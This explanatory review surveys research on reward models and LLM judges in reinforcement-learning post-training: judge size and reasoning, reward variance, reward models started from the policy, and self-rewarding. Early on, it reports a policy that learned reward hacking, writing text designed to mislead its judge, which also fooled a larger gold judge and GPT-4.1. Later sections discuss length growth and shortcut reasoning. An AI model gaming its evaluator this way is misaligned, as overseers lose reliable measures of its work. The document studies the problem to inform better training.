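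The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained three versions of the 8B judge, which wrote an average of 43 tokens, 200 tokens and 982 tokens before each score. Their agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. On average, the policies trained with judges that wrote more also improved more.

When the researchers read the policies' responses, they found that the 8B policy trained by the 4B thinking judge had stopped answering requests and was producing text designed to mislead the judge. All 100 responses they inspected used the same approach. It misled the gold judge, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to warn against this kind of response. It also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing questions of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to that of Google's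 Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

The policy trained with thinking judges learned a form of exploitation that also worked on the gold judge, so the gold score could not reveal the failure. A policy can thus exploit a much larger judge, even one that reasons before every score. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, although it uses only about 5B of them for each token. The policy had never trained against it directly.

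The two studies also disagree less than they appear to. Raychev's thinking judges learned only from verdicts. In the Meta and Yale experiment, thinking judges that learned only from verdicts also failed. The ones that did better by the gold score had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. In each study, the policies with the highest gold ratings were those whose judge worked most like the gold judge. Both experiments may have partly measured this resemblance, which would not help a developer who wants to please people.

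### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge trained only on its verdicts may reach them by any reasoning that works on the training pairs. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone says that a presentation went terribly. One reply offers sympathy and practical advice, while the other explains the physiology of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the first reply, but its stated reason is that the reply uses a bulleted list. A policy trained with this judge might learn to write lists rather than to respond kindly.

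The paper's main experiment compared two open generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Each judge then trained the same 8B policy in a separate run. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's scores on tests of science, programming and following instructions improved under the 14B judge and collapsed under the 32B one.

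To find out why, they asked Gemini 3 Pro whether the reasons behind each correct verdict matched a reference explanation.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 14B | Accuracy, 32B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, 14B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

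The larger judge gave the wrong reasons much more often. This comparison covers only one pair of judges, which differed in many other ways, and Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations. A model's stated reasons also may not be what determined its verdict. But the researchers also tested the idea by training the 14B judge further. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose slightly, to 75.5%, while its share of wrong reasons grew from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if the reasons were right too, that share fell to 29.2% and its accuracy rose to 76.3%. Judges trained in this second way also produced better policies.

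*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. Training on verdicts alone did not give judges a reliable sense of whether code was correct. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

These findings may explain why Raychev's thinking judges became less useful as they became more accurate, though nobody has examined the reasons those judges gave. A judge that relies on a shortcut stays accurate as long as the shortcut goes with good writing, but the policy then learns to satisfy the shortcut without writing well.

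### Accuracy and the size of the gaps

Test accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. PPO and GRPO use those differences to train the policy, so the policy will learn very slowly from a reward model that gives all its responses almost the same score, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed this effect using reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses a policy is likely to write. The invented scores below are for four equally likely responses, listed from best to worst.

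| Reward model | Scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, small gaps | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 6 of 6 | 0.0001 |
| Less accurate, large gaps | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 5 of 6 | 0.09 |

They proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

The second reward model's variance is 700 times the first one's. The cube root of 700 is about 9, so the minimum training time is about nine times as long with the more accurate model. This is only a lower limit, so the real difference could be larger.

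Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may easily separate a weak policy's responses, because some are fluent and others aren't, yet give nearly equal scores to everything a strong policy writes. Razin and colleagues proved that, for this reason, one reward model can work better than another for training some policies and worse for training others. A larger policy may therefore need a reward model that can make finer distinctions, which could link the two sizes even if the policy doesn't exploit the reward model.

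To check the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8B policy with several reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. The reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy. The researchers also made an artificial reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing their variance.

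| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward.

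The third row shows another way that benchmark scores can be misleading. Benchmarks mostly contain responses from other models, and this reward model was the most accurate of the trained ones on those. But it was the least accurate on the policy's own responses, which it would have to score in training, and it trained the policy poorly.

Accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs. A reward model that wrongly scores one output far above another speeds up exploitation as readily as a large, correct gap speeds up learning. In these experiments, the true reward levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

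Reward variance can't directly explain the reversal that Raychev and colleagues found. Online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two stories, so the size of the reward gap between them has no effect. The training signal depends instead on which pairs the judge gets wrong. At the start of training, a wrong choice pushes the policy as hard as the right choice would have, but in the opposite direction. A judge that errs at random on a fifth of pairs therefore still pushes the policy the right way overall, at 60% of full strength. Consistent errors are worse, as in the earlier example of the judge that missed every invented source.

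### A 400M reward model next to a 70B one

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan compared 400M-parameter reward models with a 70B-parameter one on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M, one model for each category | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| 400M, one model for everything | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

On reasoning, the 400M model did slightly better than the 70B one, which is good evidence that a model doesn't need 70B parameters to pick the better answer in pairs like these. Training made a very large difference at this size. An older reward model, also with 400M parameters, scored 38.5 on the same questions, which is worse than guessing.

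But the 400M figures come from three separate models, each trained for one category. When Pan trained a single model on all the data, the reasoning score fell to 76.7, and averaging the weights of the three models didn't produce a good general model either. A policy in training usually receives a mixture of requests, so a developer using the three models would have to sort the prompts by category and send each to the right one.

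The small models also had an easier task. They saw both answers at once and only had to choose between them, whereas reward models on RewardBench normally score each answer without seeing the other. Pan acknowledges that this makes the comparison uneven.

Pan did not train a policy with these models, so the scores don't show whether the models would stay accurate as a policy changed. In the *R-Align* experiment, the policy trained with the 32B judge collapsed even though the judge had matched a rival on three benchmarks. A 400M model could be even less reliable, or its narrow training could make it adequate for a short run on one kind of task.

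Testing this would take little compute. For a group of eight 500-token responses to a 100-token prompt, a 400M model would need about 25 trillion operations to compare all 28 pairs once, while a 70B model would need about 670 trillion to score each response separately.

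## Experiments on starting the reward model from the policy

A reward model's size can also depend on which model the developer starts from. A reward model that starts as a copy of the policy, as NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra did, has the same number of parameters as the policy. Developers have linked the reward model and the policy in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the two models share | Size of the reward model |
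|---|---|---|
| The reward model starts from the policy's weights, then trains separately | Everything up to the split | Same as the policy |
| Both models start from one base model | Pretraining | Same as the policy |
| One network produces both responses and rewards | Most layers, throughout training | No separate size |
| The policy judges its own responses | Everything | No separate size |

A developer can also start the reward model and the policy from different sizes of one model family, such as Qwen3, so that they have similar pretraining.

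### Knowing what the policy knows

Meta's researchers started the reward models in *Llama 2* (2023) from checkpoints of the chat model, so that each reward model would have the same knowledge as the chat model. They argued that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations (invented facts).

Suppose a user asks about a minor poet, and the policy learned in pretraining that she was born in 1871. A reward model that never learned this fact has no basis for scoring 1871 above 1883. It may then score an answer with a vivid, invented anecdote above a plain, correct one, which trains the policy to add confident detail whether or not it is true. A reward model that has learned the fact can learn from people's comparisons to give answers with false details lower scores.

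This argument only requires the reward model to contain at least as much knowledge as the policy, a condition that a larger model from another developer might meet as well as a copy. A copy also can't help with facts missing from both models. Meta's researchers gave no comparison with another starting point alongside the argument. They also kept collecting preference comparisons of the latest chat model's responses, because they expected the reward model's accuracy to drop quickly as those responses changed. Llama 2's results therefore can't show how much starting both models from the same checkpoint contributed.

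Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the exact starting point of InstructGPT's reward model mattered little. They started the 6B reward model from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, and got similar results from plain GPT-3 and from the version fine-tuned on human demonstrations. All three starting points came from GPT-3, so the comparison provides little evidence about reward models from a different family. The 6B reward model must also have lacked many facts stored in the 175B policy, and people still preferred the policy it trained.

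Better evidence supports Meta's premise that a reward model keeps the knowledge of its starting model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting models on the same preference data. On mathematics, the one built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6, compared with 61.7 for one built on Llama 3.1 8B and 69.9 for one built on Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen's models are themselves strong at mathematics, and here the choice of starting model made up for a tenfold difference in size.

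### Equal size, different fine-tuning

Malik and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's starting model affects the policy it trains. Their policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers. It averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. They trained it using PPO with 17 reward models of 8B parameters each. Some started from Tulu models and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model.

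The table shows reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through their data. Where two numbers appear, the researchers trained two such reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
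| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark and under best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. The one that scored 72.9 on the benchmark raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. A reward model trained on deliberately flipped labels scored only 21.9 on the benchmark, but its policy did almost as well, reaching 54.2. Nine Tulu-based reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

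The reward model and the policy were the same size in every run, so matching the policy's size didn't guarantee a good result. Matching its pretraining didn't either. The Tulu and Llama Instruct models both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so Meta's argument about missing knowledge can't easily explain the gap. The reward model didn't have to start as an exact copy of the policy, since two of the nine successful ones started from a later version of Tulu that had already been through reinforcement learning.

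The responses in the best-of-16 test came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from. The Llama-based reward models could therefore pick out good answers from the starting policy, and the problem arose only in training. Overoptimization late in a run is an unlikely cause, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so any large improvement before a decline would appear in the scores.

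One possible explanation is that the Llama-based reward models gave the policy's responses scores that were too close together. Razin and colleagues had shown that this slows learning, and that a reward model can work well for one policy but not another. The value model is another possible cause. The researchers borrowed their settings from experiments in which Ivison and colleagues started the value model from the reward model's weights. If the researchers did the same, a Llama-based value model may have predicted rewards poorly for a Tulu policy. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

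The experiment is limited because only three of the reward models came from Llama Instruct and every run used the same Tulu policy. Llama Instruct may be a poor starting point for reward models used in PPO, whatever the policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would help to settle this. If sharing an origin with the policy matters, the Llama-based reward models should do better in that test.

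Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so that both split text in the same way, because mixing tokenizers complicates the software. They therefore left reward models built on Qwen out of the PPO runs, and they also left out those built on 70B models. The results can't show whether a larger reward model would make up for starting from a different model than the policy did. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own models instead of using the finished reward model. A developer who wants a reward model larger than the policy could similarly take a larger model from the same family, fine-tune it as the policy was fine-tuned, and then train it as the reward model.

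### A common start without agreement

A shared origin doesn't ensure that the reward model can judge the policy's responses. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built policies and reward models from Llama 2 7B for answering questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They varied the amount of training data to make ten of each, with different levels of quality, then ran reinforcement learning with every pairing. Improving either model generally improved the results up to a point, after which further improvement made no difference.

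To find out why, the researchers had two policies of different quality answer 1,000 questions, then compared their best reward model's preferences with people's. The reward model and people disagreed about which answer was better in roughly 35% to 40% of cases. Some of this must be ordinary disagreement between people, since even InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other 27% of the time. But the same reward model did well at telling good reference answers from worse ones, so it had more trouble judging the policies' answers.

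Lu and colleagues then removed the questions on which people and the reward model disagreed, and the trained policy improved. They also developed an automatic way to find such questions, and filtering the training prompts with it raised performance by 4.5%. They report that larger models did not remove the mismatch. They had no reward model from another family for comparison, so their experiment shows that a common starting point isn't enough to prevent the mismatch, but not whether it helps.

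### One network for both jobs

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried to go further by making the policy and reward model a single network, a 774M version of GPT-2 with separate outputs for text and reward. They hoped this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation, because it could use whatever the network learned as a policy. It would also save the computation of running a separate reward model.

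Several attempts to use one network as both policy and reward model failed because the policy had far more training data. It trained on 2 million responses, but the researchers had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model. Each policy update changes the layers that the reward output relies on, so that output needs regular retraining to stay accurate. With so few labels, the network had to be trained on each one many times, and it overfitted. Ziegler and colleagues published no figures for these attempts. In their main experiments they used two separate networks, and they always retrained the reward model from the original language model, not from the current policy.

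Labels are less scarce today. Liu and colleagues had 26 million preference pairs for their Skywork reward models, so a developer could have more labels than policy responses. The 2019 failure is therefore weak evidence against sharing a network now.

DPO combines the two models completely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that a policy trained directly on preferences can itself serve as a reward model. Apart from a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, the implied reward is

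β · log(policy's probability / reference model's probability).

If β is 0.1 and the policy is now twice as likely as the reference model to write a response, the implied reward is about 0.07. Using this implied reward avoids the question of how large a separate reward model should be, but it may give worse results, since Swamy and colleagues got better summaries with a separate reward model.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a newer method that keeps two networks but feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model. The reward model still produces its own final representation of the text. A small added module uses this representation to select relevant information from the policy's last layer, and the scoring layer computes a reward from a mixture of the two. The reward model's own representation dominates the mixture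 early in training, and the policy's states gain weight later.

After each policy update, R2M retrains only the added module and the scoring layer, which adds little computation. It uses no new human labels, and instead treats the highest-reward response to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-reward response as the loser. It also widens the gaps between scores, which tend to shrink as the policy's responses become more alike.

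The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B policy | Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| GRPO with a fixed reward model | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| Policy's states added, no retraining | 17.4% | 25.6% |
| Scoring layer retrained, no policy states | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Policy's states added, with retraining | 25.8% | 35.6% |

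Adding the policy's states without retraining made the reward model worse than leaving them out. With retraining, the states helped both policies, and the responses were shorter than those from ordinary GRPO, so the gains didn't come from longer responses. In a test with a similar algorithm, replacing the Llama policy's states with random noise lowered its win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the states carried real information.

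It is less clear why the states help. Huang and colleagues think they keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. But the states also give the reward model a second model's representation of every response, which might help as an ensemble does. Using states from a frozen copy of the policy would separate these explanations. R2M also learns from the reward model's own rankings, so nothing external corrects it if those rankings favour the wrong kind of response. The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments, so they can't rule out exploitation that GPT-4 would miss.

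In the runs with a fixed reward model, Huang and colleagues used the Llama-based 8B Skywork model to train both the Qwen and Llama policies. The Qwen policy's win rate rose by 7.2 points and the Llama policy's by 6.6, so a reward model from another family, with another tokenizer, could train a policy successfully, at least by this measure. But the Qwen policy's responses became 36% longer, compared with 17% for the Llama policy, and its score on MT-Bench, another test of conversation, fell slightly.

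*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) applies a related idea to image generation. Its reward model scores the compressed representation that the image generator works with, so the system doesn't have to produce the finished image. Calculating rewards this way took 71% fewer operations than with a leading reward model that scores finished images.

### Policies that judge themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B both to write responses and to judge them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times from 0 to 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers averaged each response's scores, used DPO to train the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and then repeated the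 process with the improved model as both writer and judge.

| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3 |
| After one round of self-judging | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7 |

The model became a slightly better judge without new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following, so it improves as the model gets better at following instructions. The judge would keep up with the policy if this continued over many rounds, but the gain was only three points on a small test set, and the experiment stopped after two rounds of self-judging.

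Response length more than doubled, which could mean that the model had learned to reward its own long answers. The researchers acknowledge that length may have affected the win rates and leave open whether reward hacking can happen in this setup. They also preferred the later versions in their own blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts.

Self-judging did not improve performance in mathematics. The researchers attribute this partly to their example prompts, few of which required reasoning, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers.

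A follow-up called Meta-Rewarding also trains the model to judge. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Meta-Rewarding's developers worried that a judge that stopped improving would lead to reward hacking, so they had the model evaluate its own judgments and trained it on the better ones. However, if the model has learned something false, that error may affect its answer, its judgment of the answer and its evaluation of that judgment.

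### Shared blind spots

A reward model that shares the policy's knowledge is likely to share its gaps and errors too. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that using one model as both policy and reward model can make it harder to ensure accurate rewards. If the policy has learned a popular myth as fact, a reward model copied from it may reward answers that repeat the myth, even without reward hacking.

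Malik and colleagues found some evidence that reward models inherit weaknesses from the models they start from. Reward models started from later versions of Tulu 3 8B were better at most subjects but worse at safety, where the score fell from 89.8 to about 86. The Tulu models had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

They also tested whether reward models favour text from the model they started from. They collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and had each reward model rank them. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models did, and each of the other families also favoured its own. The preference was slight, but it remained when they compared only reward models trained on the same data.

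This preference may do little harm in training. If a reward model adds the same bonus to everything the policy writes, the bonus cancels out when PPO or GRPO compares each response's score with the policy's usual score. The preference would matter more if the reward model gave the largest bonus to the policy's most typical responses, because training would then make those responses even more likely.

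*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the policy's own probability of writing it. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the optimal policy after each round has probabilities proportional to the squares of the previous ones. Suppose a policy gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This helps if the first answer is correct, but if it is a common misconception, the policy ends up repeating it almost every time. A judge that writes out its reasons may do better, since a model can sometimes recognise a mistake that it would also make.

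The ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* suggest that reward models with separate pretraining may share fewer errors, but a policy's misleading responses can still fool a model of different origin. In the Meta and Yale experiment, those that a Qwen policy learned to write also fooled GPT-4.1. The existing experiments don't measure how much a shared blind spot harms a trained policy, whereas in the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, a common origin came with an advantage of about three to six points when the preference data was the same.

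Information from outside both models can also correct shared errors. Moonshot used this approach for Kimi K2, a policy with about a trillion parameters that judges its own responses to open-ended requests. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learned to judge from preference data during supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it compared its responses in pairs using written rubrics, some of which Moonshot designed to prevent reward hacking.

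Moonshot also kept updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A program that checks answers isn't affected by the model's misconceptions, so it can correct the judge on those tasks. Moonshot hoped this would also improve the judge's judgments on tasks such as creative writing, but the report's description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge. To find factual claims that the available text did not support, Moonshot trained another model instead of relying on self-judging. Using one set of weights as both policy and judge would also save about 2,000 gigabytes of memory compared with storing a second model of the same size.
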